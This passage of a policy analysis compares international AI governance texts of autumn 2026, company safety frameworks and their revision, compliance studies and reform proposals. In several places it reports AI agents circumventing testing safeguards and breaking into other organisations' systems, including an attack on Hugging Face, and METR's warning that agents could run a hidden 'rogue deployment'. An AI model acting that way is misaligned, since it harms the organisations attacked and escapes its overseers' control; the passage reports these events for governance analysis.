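An accident can also move the ranges. Suppose voters in the host country are so alarmed that they reject anything below 5, while the great power does not change its position. Now no text suits all three, but the host and the companies can still agree on a stricter text, from 5 to 6.

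We have to be careful when we apply this to real governments, because they don't publish their win-sets. If we infer a government's limit from its refusal to sign, we can't then use that limit to explain the refusal. A single scale also leaves out objections to the forum itself. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, yet in September 2026 it recommended embedded evaluators to American companies in an accord of its own. It might have accepted much of a European text if Washington had proposed the same words.

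### Two very different texts in September

Governments produced three international texts on AI within ten weeks in the autumn of 2026. The texts are useful to compare because all three came after the same security incidents but had different hosts and signatories.

| | Carolina Principles | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 September | 21 September | 9 November |
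| Led by | United States | Finland and Norway | France |
| Signatories | G20 ministers, including those of China and Russia | 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission | 6 governments, 10 companies and 4 civil society bodies on the day |
| Notable absences | South Africa, which the host did not invite to the year's meetings | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India | United States, China, Google and Meta |
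| Main request | Use existing rules and add new ones only where those fall short | Test models before release and explore an international institution | Evaluate models by common methods, share warnings and be able to shut models down |
| Who bears most of the cost | Nobody in particular | AI companies, none of which signed | The companies that signed |

The American text came from a meeting of G20 ministers at Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The U.S. Department of Commerce and the White House science office hosted the meeting, according to the department's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Under the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, governments should apply "existing sector-specific regulatory approaches to emerging technologies, where appropriate", according to MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*. Infocom reports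 that they should also avoid creating new regulators and work more closely with companies when assessing technologies.

The Tribune's *G20 Ministerial* lists the six subjects of the ministers' wider statement, including technical training, intellectual property, supply chains and rules that limit regulatory burdens. Safety appears under technical standards, alongside making systems work together. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reported that the ministers had overcome political differences to reach consensus. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it had taken an enormous amount of work.

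The principles were easier to agree on than Lutnick's remark suggests. Báo Gia Lai's *G20 thống nhất nguyên tắc định hướng quản lý AI* (2026), a Vietnamese report, explains that they only guide policy and each country continues to make its own rules. China and the EU, which already regulate AI, could therefore support them without repealing anything. The words "where appropriate" matter most to the EU, because its AI Act covers many sectors at once and so does not fit the principle well.

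At Chapel Hill, according to Infocom, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, supported innovation but pointed to recent attacks by uncontrolled models and insisted on close international coordination. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also said international standards and oversight were needed. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said governments should regulate actual harm instead of hypothetical risks. The consensus is much closer to Huang's position, which the host shared. G20 leaders are due to adopt the principles formally at their December meeting in Miami.

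Nineteen days after Chapel Hill, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call for Control at the United Nations in New York, as WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported. The full text, in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is less than a page long. Its three requests are for companies, for governments and regional organisations, and for members of the UN:

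- Companies should develop "transparent safety protocols", including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

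Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency's inspectors can enter a site because its government has accepted legal duties. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency.

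Even the word "mandatory" is weaker than it sounds, because the leaders did not say who would make the testing mandatory. The testing is part of protocols that companies would develop. A signatory could pass a law requiring the tests or wait for companies to adopt them.

Most signatories have no leading laboratory, so the Call would mainly burden American and Chinese companies. This helps explain how 20 countries could agree on stricter language than the G20, and why those with the most influence over the laboratories stayed out. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that the EU and the United States could act at once by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking, and by making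 developers liable. His criticism applies particularly to the EU's own president, who had signed the Call.

Australia, Canada, Germany, Türkiye and the EU belong to the G20 and also signed the Call. At the start of the month they agreed in the Carolina Principles to avoid new regulators, and before the end of it they proposed an international institution. The two positions are narrowly compatible, since the Carolina Principles cover domestic rules and allow exceptions, and the signatories of the Call agreed only to explore an institution.

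### Who signed the Call for Control?

Sources differ slightly on the number of signatories. Twenty-two people from 20 countries and the European Commission signed, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. This agrees with the total in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 21 countries and the Commission. The difference may come from counting Finland twice or from a new signature.

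France's position has caused more confusion. Its name is missing from the Finnish list, and the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* described it as a non-signatory. Stanciuc and Hindustan Times also reported its absence. The Call remained open to other leaders, so France could have joined later, and the safest statement is that it did not sign at the launch. Seven weeks later, the Paris Call listed the Finnish and Norwegian text among the work it builds on, which shows French approval of the initiative but is not a signature.

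### What the Paris Call contains

The French text is the longest of the three and the only one that companies signed. The table sorts its promises by group. The middle column lists what signatories "commit" or "agree" to do, and the right-hand column lists what they only "recognize", "acknowledge" or intend to explore.

| Who | Promises | Weaker undertakings |
|---|---|---|
| Policy makers, researchers and developers together | Build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks; publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and a public repository; comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise; share information and early warnings | See value in better reporting of serious cyber and AI control incidents; explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help |
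| Policy makers | Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | See a need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| Developers of frontier models | Disclose capabilities, limits and known risks; support independent evaluation where appropriate; build mechanisms to shut models down; work on clear governance with independent oversight | Acknowledge the risk when people strip safeguards from a model; see the importance of continuous risk management, monitoring, internal red-teaming and protection for internal researchers |
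| Civil society bodies | None of their own | None of their own |

The most strongly worded promise is "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but the standards are whatever the competent national authorities have set or recognised. In a country with demanding standards, a developer has probably promised only to obey the law, and elsewhere the promise does not yet require anything. American testing before release is voluntary, so Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI could sign without knowing how much the promise will require of them if American authorities later set or recognise such standards.

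The clause on shutting models down is more specific. Developers promised to build mechanisms that can restrict, pause or stop a model, including during training and internal use. But the clause does not specify when a developer must use them, and it covers only operations "within their control", which leaves out a model that someone else has downloaded. That exclusion suits Mistral, Black Forest Labs and other signatories that publish models openly, since they could not switch off every copy.

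The wording is also softer on a related problem, abliteration, in which people remove a downloaded model's safeguards by editing its weights. Developers only "acknowledge" this risk and the importance of addressing it, while wanting to preserve the benefits of open models for research and innovation. The available drafts do not show who asked for this compromise. A firmer promise would have been easy for a company that keeps its weights secret and hard for one that gives them away, but both could accept the softer wording.

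The promise to support independent evaluation has the most qualifications. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer could refuse a tester by saying that the model is not risky enough, that the request is inappropriate or that the company has never allowed such testing before. An outsider would find it very hard to prove that the refusal broke the promise.

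On liability, the policy makers recognised a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, both to protect those affected and to give companies "legal certainty for their economic development". Victims and companies would both benefit from clear rules, but they would want different ones, and the signatories did not choose between them. For example, a law that made developers pay for every escape would be clear, but so would a law that exempted them.

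The whistleblower clause is the clearest duty for governments, because it needs no agreement between countries. Each policy maker promised to offer employees and others a secure channel for raising concerns about systemic risks without retaliation. An outsider can check fairly easily whether a government has opened one. The channel could also give governments information about companies that doesn't come from the companies themselves.

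The Paris Call has no timetable, and Libnanews noted that the Élysée's announcement mentioned no penalties. BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The signatories did not set a date for the common framework, appoint anyone to run the repository or schedule a meeting to review progress. The companies at Seoul had at least accepted a deadline for publishing their safety frameworks.

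### Who signed in Paris, and who only attended?

The first list, which the Prime Minister of Canada published on 9 November, consisted of six governments, ten companies and four civil society bodies. All the governments except France had signed the Call for Control in September. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

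The companies' promises affect the ten differently. Those on disclosure, shutdown and outside testing are for "developers of frontier models". Much of that passage may not apply to Hugging Face, which mainly hosts models made by others, or to Synthesia, which sells AI-generated video. It matters far more for OpenAI and Anthropic. Their signatures also reduce the problem in the worked example, because a text that their government refused now covers two of the country's leading laboratories, though still not Google or Meta.

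The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, but their governments were missing from the Canadian list. Government.nl added them a day later and dates all the signatures to 9 November. Either the three joined after the first list came out or that list was incomplete. The United States is on neither list.

Britain and Japan may have needed more time to consult at home. Their public statements suggest what each government wanted its supporters to hear. Libnanews reported that Downing Street's account of the meeting linked cooperation on risk to better treatment for cancer and dementia. That link and the Japanese prime minister's emphasis on different national approaches both make a safety agreement easier to defend to people who worry about its cost.

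A country's absence does not always mean that it refused to sign. Germany, Australia, Singapore and Kenya signed the Call for Control but are missing from the Paris lists, and ABC Color does not mention their leaders among the participants. The United States is different because Bessent attended and his government had already turned down a similar French proposal at the G7.

The Élysée copy includes the word "verification", but the Canadian copy omits it. Verification means checking whether someone has kept a promise, so this is a difference of substance. Neither version explains the difference. Canada had endorsed verification in the Call for Control, so the omission is not evidence that it opposes the idea.

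The difference has little practical effect for now, because the word appears only in the introduction and the commitments in both versions lack a verification system. Independent evaluation could provide some verification if developers decide that it is appropriate.

### How the incidents of summer 2026 brought safety back

Safety had almost disappeared from the summit texts before 2026. The Paris statement of February 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to sign, mentions it in a list with linguistic diversity and consumer protection. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) describes the statement as meant to align AI with the UN's development goals. The New Delhi Declaration a year later left out the word "safety".

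In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. The Call for Control says that AI systems have recently been seen "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access". This closely matches the attack on Hugging Face, and cash.ch reports that such cases prompted the initiative. Støre gave a slightly different reason, telling the newspaper VG that he was responding to concerns from people at AI companies. The two reasons are compatible, since the incidents made those concerns much easier to believe.

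The incidents also influenced the details of the Paris Call. Its signatories included "AI control incidents" among the events that governments and companies should report to each other. They also extended the shutdown mechanisms to training and internal use. A promise limited to released models would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, itself a signatory, because that attack began in a test inside OpenAI.

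The Carolina Principles complicate this explanation. Ministers adopted them after the same incidents, and Virkkunen raised the attacks at the meeting, but the published summaries contain little about them. An incident apparently changes a text only when the host wants the change or has to accept it. France and the Nordic countries were willing to write about loss of control. The United States wanted a text about growth, and the text needed the agreement of every G20 member.

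This resembles the version of the worked example in which an accident raises the host's minimum but does not change the great power's position. After the summer, governments that wanted stricter language got it by signing with fewer partners. US officials did make more use of testing before release at home, so the incidents may have changed what the United States thinks is necessary without changing what it will sign.

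### The drafters' devices

Negotiators who cannot agree on a strict text can still find words that everyone will sign. They repeatedly use the same few devices, each of which has a legitimate purpose.

The most common change is to add a qualifier such as "where appropriate". In the Carolina Principles, the phrase protects governments that want to regulate more than the host would like, while in the Paris Call it protects companies that want less evaluation than the campaigners would like. Some flexibility is sensible, because not every small update needs a full independent evaluation. The qualifier becomes a problem when the party that made the promise also decides when it applies, as the companies do under the Seoul commitments. A drafter could keep the flexibility by letting an AI institute decide what is appropriate, or by asking companies to publish their reasons whenever they refuse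 a test.

Drafters can also remove objections by narrowing the scope of a promise. The Paris Call does this with its limits to "non-sensitive" findings and to models within a developer's control. Excluding military uses does the same for governments at the UN. A narrow promise can still be strict, and is often easier to check than a broad one with many qualifications. But the exclusion may cover the cases that matter most. For example, the findings that would most worry other governments are likely to be sensitive.

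Deferral means agreeing to settle something later. Leaders who could not have agreed on an international AI agency could agree to "explore" one. In Paris they agreed to something more preliminary, which was to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what its scope might be. Deferral is reasonable when the facts are uncertain or when experts need to work out a method. It works best with a deadline and someone in charge, but the Paris Call has neither.

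The Paris signatories also left much of the technical work to the network of AI institutes, which they want to help make evaluation methods comparable. The United States belongs to that network, so it can influence the methods behind the Paris Call without having signed it. Bahrain has signed but is not a member of the network. This arrangement suits the United States and may also help the signatories, since American laboratories are more likely to use methods that American testers accept.

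When none of this is enough, negotiators can write separate texts for separate signatories. At Seoul, companies made promises in their own document, so governments did not have to take responsibility for them. The New Delhi charter on AI resources, which governments only noted, was also a separate text. By the autumn of 2026 there were separate forums as well, and a government could choose the one whose text suited it. This lets willing countries move ahead without waiting for the most reluctant one. It also makes it easier to refuse, because the United States could stay out of the Paris Call and still point to an international agreement on AI that it had written itself.

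## Have the promises been kept, and what makes them last?

It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise that applies only "where appropriate". The Seoul commitments are easier to check than most, because each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. There is good evidence on whether each company published its framework, fair evidence on whether the framework contains what the company promised, and little evidence on whether the company then followed it.

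### Did the companies publish?

Twenty companies had signed the commitment by the time of the Paris summit, and twelve of them had published a framework by the end of 2025. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, count the other eight as having failed to honour it. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, names only six companies that had published nothing towards the commitment: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI from China, Mistral from France, Inflection AI from the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, so both had partly met the commitment.

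*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected every public version of these frameworks that Zhu could retrieve, still counted twelve publishers in September 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found no framework from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and recommended that Mistral publish one. France nevertheless accepted Mistral's signature on the Paris Call that November. South Korea, Samsung's home country, had hosted the Seoul summit, so a host government does not necessarily make its own companies comply.

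If Samsung or Inflection builds no frontier model, as either could say in its defence, then it had nothing to promise at Seoul and took credit for signing anyway.

The summits may deserve some credit for up to nine of the other twelve companies' policies. The remaining three, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had theirs before they signed at Seoul, and Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, before the first summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in the days before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline mattered. According to Dennis and colleagues, Britain's AI institute and the research organisation GovAI also followed up with companies at a conference in November 2024, where they gave detailed updates on their frameworks. The EU's AI Act gave companies another reason to write a framework, but it did not require them to publish it just before the Paris summit.

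### Do the frameworks contain what the companies promised?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 54 per cent.

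The totals are low partly because the frameworks were judged against standards like the nuclear industry's, which nobody at Seoul promised to match. The scores on individual criteria are more informative, because some cover things the companies did promise. They promised thresholds for intolerable risk, yet every framework scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many use words such as "severe" without saying how severity would be measured. The companies also promised to stop in extreme cases, but most frameworks say that the company "may consider" pausing or will pause "as appropriate", and do not make clear who makes the final decision. Some measure risk relative to competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, others could follow without breaking their own rules.

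Stelling and her co-authors worked at SaferAI, which would gain from stricter rules, but they published their reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so a company can identify any it thinks are wrong. The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for tighter control of AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies. The experts' grades for safety frameworks ranged from B– for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. Both groups ranked Anthropic first but found its thresholds too vague.

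A company can also publish a good framework and weaken it later. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and compared each change with the company's own account of it. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, who must act, when or how strong the duty is. He then measured the share of material changes that the company had failed to identify. Suppose a revision makes 20 material changes, and the company's announcement describes 8 properly, mentions 6 without saying what changed and omits 6. The strict measure counts both the unexplained and the omitted changes as silent, which makes 12 of the 20, or 60 per cent. The lenient measure counts only the 6 omitted changes, or 30 per cent.

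The real figures were close to those in this example, at 64 per cent on the strict measure and 30 per cent on the lenient one. Three quarters of the changes he traced weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were more often silent about weakening (70 per cent) than about strengthening (52 per cent). Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of every revision since version 2.2 of its policy, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

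Zhu's method is a reason for some caution about these numbers. He used an AI system from Anthropic's Claude family for the first round of coding, and nobody else coded the changes independently. Repeated runs of the same model gave closely matching results, but they could share the same mistakes. He also classed a commitment that became stronger in one way and weaker in another as weakened, which raises the 75 per cent. Even so, a reader who relied on the companies' announcements would have missed a lot.

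### Did conduct follow?

Companies' conduct is the hardest to check because much of it happens in private. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) said only that implementation "can be mixed".

The clearest case of a company acting on its framework came in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed one of its capability thresholds, so it launched the model with stronger protection against theft and jailbreaks, as its policy required. But the policy was older than the summits, so Anthropic would probably have done the same without the Seoul summit.

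In other cases, whether a company has kept its promise depends on how generously one reads its wording. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. The clause can be read either way, but it appears to be meant for jumps like this one, of more than 50 points. No independent body can settle such a dispute before a release.

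Zhang and colleagues report that seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate set of safety commitments at home in December 2024, under a state-backed industry alliance. A survey by the social enterprise Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations. The gap between what companies promise and what they publish is therefore not limited to commitments made at the summits.

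The largest study of signatories' conduct covers the promises that American companies made to the White House in 2023. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using words from the original text. Two of the researchers independently scored 16 companies on their public documents up to the end of 2024, and agreed on about three quarters of the scores before discussing the rest. The average company met 53.3 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83.3 per cent and Apple worst with 13.3 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

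Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The study's summary gives their average as 17 per cent and its results section gives 22.9 per cent. Only the lower figure is possible, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above 66.7 per cent, so the average could not be higher than 20.8 per cent. A company that scored zero may still have good security and sensible reasons not to describe it in public.

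The study also suggests that companies did much of this for their own reasons. Every company reported what its models could do, which helps to sell them, but none met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, while those that joined in September averaged 44.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues think the early signatories' business practices probably already suited the commitments better.

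The White House scheme is only indirect evidence about the summits. The companies made their promises to their own country's government, which can regulate them or stop buying from them, while a foreign summit host can usually do neither. Only ten of the sixteen companies also signed at Seoul, and the scoring stopped before the Seoul frameworks were due. Still, the scheme shows that leading companies can sign the same vague text and differ widely in how much they do to carry it out.

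### How well do governments comply?

The University of Toronto's G7 Research Group monitors whether governments keep their G7 promises. It gives each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and –1 for none, then averages the scores and converts the average to a percentage, with 0 becoming 50 per cent. If five of eight members comply fully with a promise and three comply partly, the average is 0.625, which the group would report as about 81 per cent.

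John Kirton's finding that members keep most of their AI promises rests on this method, whose limits matter particularly for AI. Fully keeping an easy promise counts as much as fully keeping a promise to pass a law. The group selects which promises to monitor, so its average depends on that choice. A high score also doesn't show that the summit changed anything, because a government that was already funding AI for small businesses would score well on a promise to support them.

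The scores also cover governments and not companies. A perfect score would not reveal whether any developer follows the Hiroshima code.

### The promise to pause

The promise to stop developing a dangerous model has fared worse than the promise to publish. In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company cited collective action problems, like that of the two laboratories that each race because the other might. METR's policy director feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and no single step causes alarm.

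The Future of Life Institute found by June 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the companies had made their restraint depend on what competitors did. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic now revises its policy more often, with four versions between September 2023 and May 2025 and five more between February and September 2026.

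Anthropic published the change and its reasons, as the Seoul text requires. But at Seoul it also promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. A policy without a commitment to pause is hard to reconcile with that promise, and no summit organiser is responsible for asking Anthropic to explain.

Anthropic and OpenAI weakened the promise but then did part of what it had required. Both paused some training later in the year, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI paused in September. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that Anthropic later pushed back its releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

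The summits deserve little credit for these pauses. The companies had seen what their systems could do, many employees were alarmed, and governments were talking about new laws. Years of writing safety frameworks may have made a pause easier to organise, but there is no comparable company without a framework to test this against.

The pauses were also easier to accept than the original promise. A company that delays training for six weeks knows roughly what it will lose, but one that promises to stop until its safeguards are adequate may have to wait indefinitely. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported having the option of a wider slowdown, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped together under terms that everyone could verify, and neither offered to go first. By November Anthropic had paused first, but for a short period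 that it chose itself.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The American government responded to the incidents with another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. Google and Meta were the two large American laboratories missing from the Paris Call. The text is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

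Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevents them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor assesses the controls independently.
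- An independent committee of the board reviews the audit reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement. It sets no capability threshold and does not oblige a company to stop. The audit reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes publishing them.

A second meeting between officials and the companies, on 3 December, made the accord more precise. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to hold the board committee's first meeting by that January date. These deadlines are better than any in the Paris Call. It is too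 early to say whether the companies will meet them. Outsiders will find it easier to learn whether a company has hired an auditor than what the auditor found.

The companies negotiated the accord outside the summits, with the one government that had recently restricted their products. It came after the July attack on Hugging Face and Dario Amodei's September essay. The accord is voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving it legal force.

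Existing law could also be used to enforce a voluntary promise. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The commission has long held that a company deceives its customers when it breaks its own published privacy policy. It could make the same argument against a company that advertises safety controls but does not use them, although the case would be difficult if the promise were vague.

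### Why choose an agreement nobody can enforce?

Governments often choose non-binding agreements even when they intend to keep them. The standard explanation comes from Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), which describes agreements by three features: how legally binding they are, how precise the text is, and whether the parties give someone else authority to interpret and apply it. "Hard" law is strong on all three, and an agreement becomes "softer" as it weakens on any of them.

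| Instrument | Legal obligation | Precision | Who interprets or applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | None | Exact about publishing a framework, loose about thresholds | The company |
| Hiroshima code and OECD reports | None | Exact about reporting, loose about conduct | The company; OECD staff check that reports are complete |
| White House accord | None | Has dates, but leaves the content of controls open | The company, its auditor and its board |
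| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with a binding law | Fairly exact, with deadlines for reporting incidents | The EU's AI Office |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Binding | Exact about publishing and reporting; companies set their own thresholds | State authorities, with fines of up to $1 million |

Abbott and Snidal argued that soft law is quicker to negotiate and requires governments to give up less sovereignty. It lets them learn about an uncertain problem before they set the rules, and helps strong and weak states to compromise. These advantages all apply to AI. The Seoul negotiators had six months, nobody knew how to write a precise threshold, and the United States now rejects any global regulator. Insisting on binding law would probably have produced no text.

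But they also argued that states have more reason to want hard law when cheating is tempting and would seriously harm the others. That describes a race between AI laboratories quite well. The case for soft law was therefore strongest when the risks were least understood, and it weakens as the incidents become clearer and the money at stake grows. Computer Weekly quoted Yoshua Bengio in May 2024 as saying that the Seoul commitments would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

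The theory is about states and fits company promises only loosely. It also explains equally well the behavior of a government that wants to learn before it legislates and one that would rather never legislate, and only a government's later conduct will show which kind it is.

### What makes a promise last?

A promise is durable if it is still in force and people still act on it after governments, markets or technology have changed. Plausible explanations of why some promises last are that somebody with a budget is responsible for them, they demand little of the strongest party, independent monitors check them, or a legislature turns them into law. The table compares some of the main cases.

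| Promise or project | Funded owner? | Cheap for the strongest party? | Independent check? | Legal force? | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety frameworks | Partly; Britain followed it up before Paris | Yes | Yes, by researchers | In some places | 12 of 20 companies published |
| Stopping if a model is too dangerous | No | No | Very little | No general duty | Four leading companies weakened their pledges |
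| International AI Safety Report | Yes, Britain | Yes | Not applicable | No | Continues without American backing |
| AI institutes | Yes, governments | Mostly | Little | Varies | Continue, some with new names and aims |
| OECD reports on the Hiroshima code | Yes, the OECD | Yes | Only for completeness | No | Continue in a shorter form |
| British testing of American models | Yes, Britain | No | It is itself a check | No | Britain lost some access and regained it |

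An organisation or procedure usually survives because someone with a budget is responsible for it. The expert report outlasted the British government that commissioned it because civil servants still had the job of producing it. The OECD's staff kept the Hiroshima reports going through several G7 presidencies. Progress on the Seoul commitments slowed after Paris, when there was no further deadline and nobody was responsible for the eight companies that had missed the last one.

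A budget keeps people working on a promise, but it does not prevent the owner from changing the promise or a stronger party from blocking the work. The American government kept its AI institute and changed its purpose. Anthropic had plenty of money and staff for its own policy, yet removed the most important promise in it. Britain's institute is well funded, but for several weeks it could not test some new models because the American government had asked the companies to wait.

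What a company has to give up to keep a promise better explains which parts of an agreement survive. The same companies signed the promises to publish and to stop on the same day, in the same document. Publishing took some staff time, while stopping could have meant giving up a model and perhaps a lead over competitors. Most companies published, but the leading ones retreated from the promise to stop. This is about the fairest comparison the summits offer, although publishing also had a deadline and was much easier to check.

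This explanation would be circular if we called a promise cheap only after seeing that companies kept it, but the difference in cost between these two promises was obvious in advance. The autumn pauses are better evidence against the explanation, since they were expensive and happened anyway. A company will accept a high cost when it is frightened enough, but it decides for itself how long to do so.

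Independent monitoring has so far exposed broken promises more than it has prevented them. METR publicly named the companies without frameworks, and the total was the same nine months later. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR got a closer look at four companies, which voluntarily let it examine their most capable internal models and some private information about how they used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. That was a valuable warning in the months before the attack on Hugging Face, but METR could not make anyone act on it.

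The promise to write safety frameworks has gone furthest towards becoming law. The EU's code of practice of July 2025 commits signatories to write one before they put a model on the market. The code is voluntary, but it is an accepted way to comply with the AI Act, and companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. The code also calls for a report within two days if a model causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. California, New York and Illinois have turned to statutes. California's took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's is similar, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated breaches.

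These laws also apply to companies that never signed anything at a summit, and a company cannot simply withdraw from them. The summits probably contributed to them indirectly. The Seoul commitments helped spread this type of framework from three companies to twelve, and a practice is easier to require by law when most of the industry already follows it. However, Anthropic invented this type of framework before Bletchley, and the EU had settled the AI Act's main duties for such models before Seoul.

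The laws have done more to keep companies' frameworks in place than to preserve the promises in them. Less than two months after California's statute took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The statute lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu points out that neither California nor the EU requires companies to list each change in their explanation, so an explanation can satisfy the law without telling readers what was removed.

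A law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework may even discourage it from promising much. The fines are probably too small for this to matter much yet, since a million dollars is trivial to a company such as Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

Laws can also be overridden. New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, and the proposed federal Frontier AI Act would override state laws like it for three years.

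## Which changes to the forums would change the incentives?

No summit can fine a company or shut it out of a market, and only a few places have laws that can. Some reformers therefore want to make the summits more permanent, so that somebody is always checking whether earlier promises are kept. Others want to set up a body that would examine models and, in some proposals, could keep them off the market.

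Either reform changes a company's incentives only if it raises the penalty for breaking a promise or makes a breach easier to detect. In the earlier example of two laboratories, the penalty multiplied by the probability of detection had to be more than 1 to deter racing. If the penalty is exclusion from a market worth 10, catching one breach in nine is enough.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who appoints its leaders | Who sees the models | How it covers Chinese developers |
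|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent structure for the summits | Probably the core governments | Core governments choose the hosts and sit on the agenda committee | Nobody new | China would be a core member, and leading companies could attend |
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly AI companies | Not settled | The body, federal agencies and US national laboratories | They would have to pass its tests to enter the American market, once testing is compulsory |
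| Amodei's federal agency | Not settled | Not settled, though US presidents usually appoint agency heads | The agency, or private testers that the government authorises | Mainly through limits on their access to chips |
| International institution | Not settled | Not settled | Whomever its members agree to admit | Only if China joins |

### A permanent structure for the summits

Velasco and colleagues published the fullest plan for the summits a week before the Paris summit of February 2025. Their co-authors included staff of Google DeepMind and of several Chinese research institutes, though not every author agreed with every recommendation. They proposed that:

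- A core group would deal only with the governance of the most advanced AI. It might have sixteen members, including the United States, China, India and the EU, with the leading companies as members or observers.
- The host would run a second, wider track on AI in the public interest, and choose its subjects.
- Hosting would rotate between regions. Core countries in each region would bid, and the group would choose two years ahead.
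- The previous, current and next hosts would work together, an arrangement known as a troika.
- A small permanent team would serve several summits in a row alongside each host's own staff.
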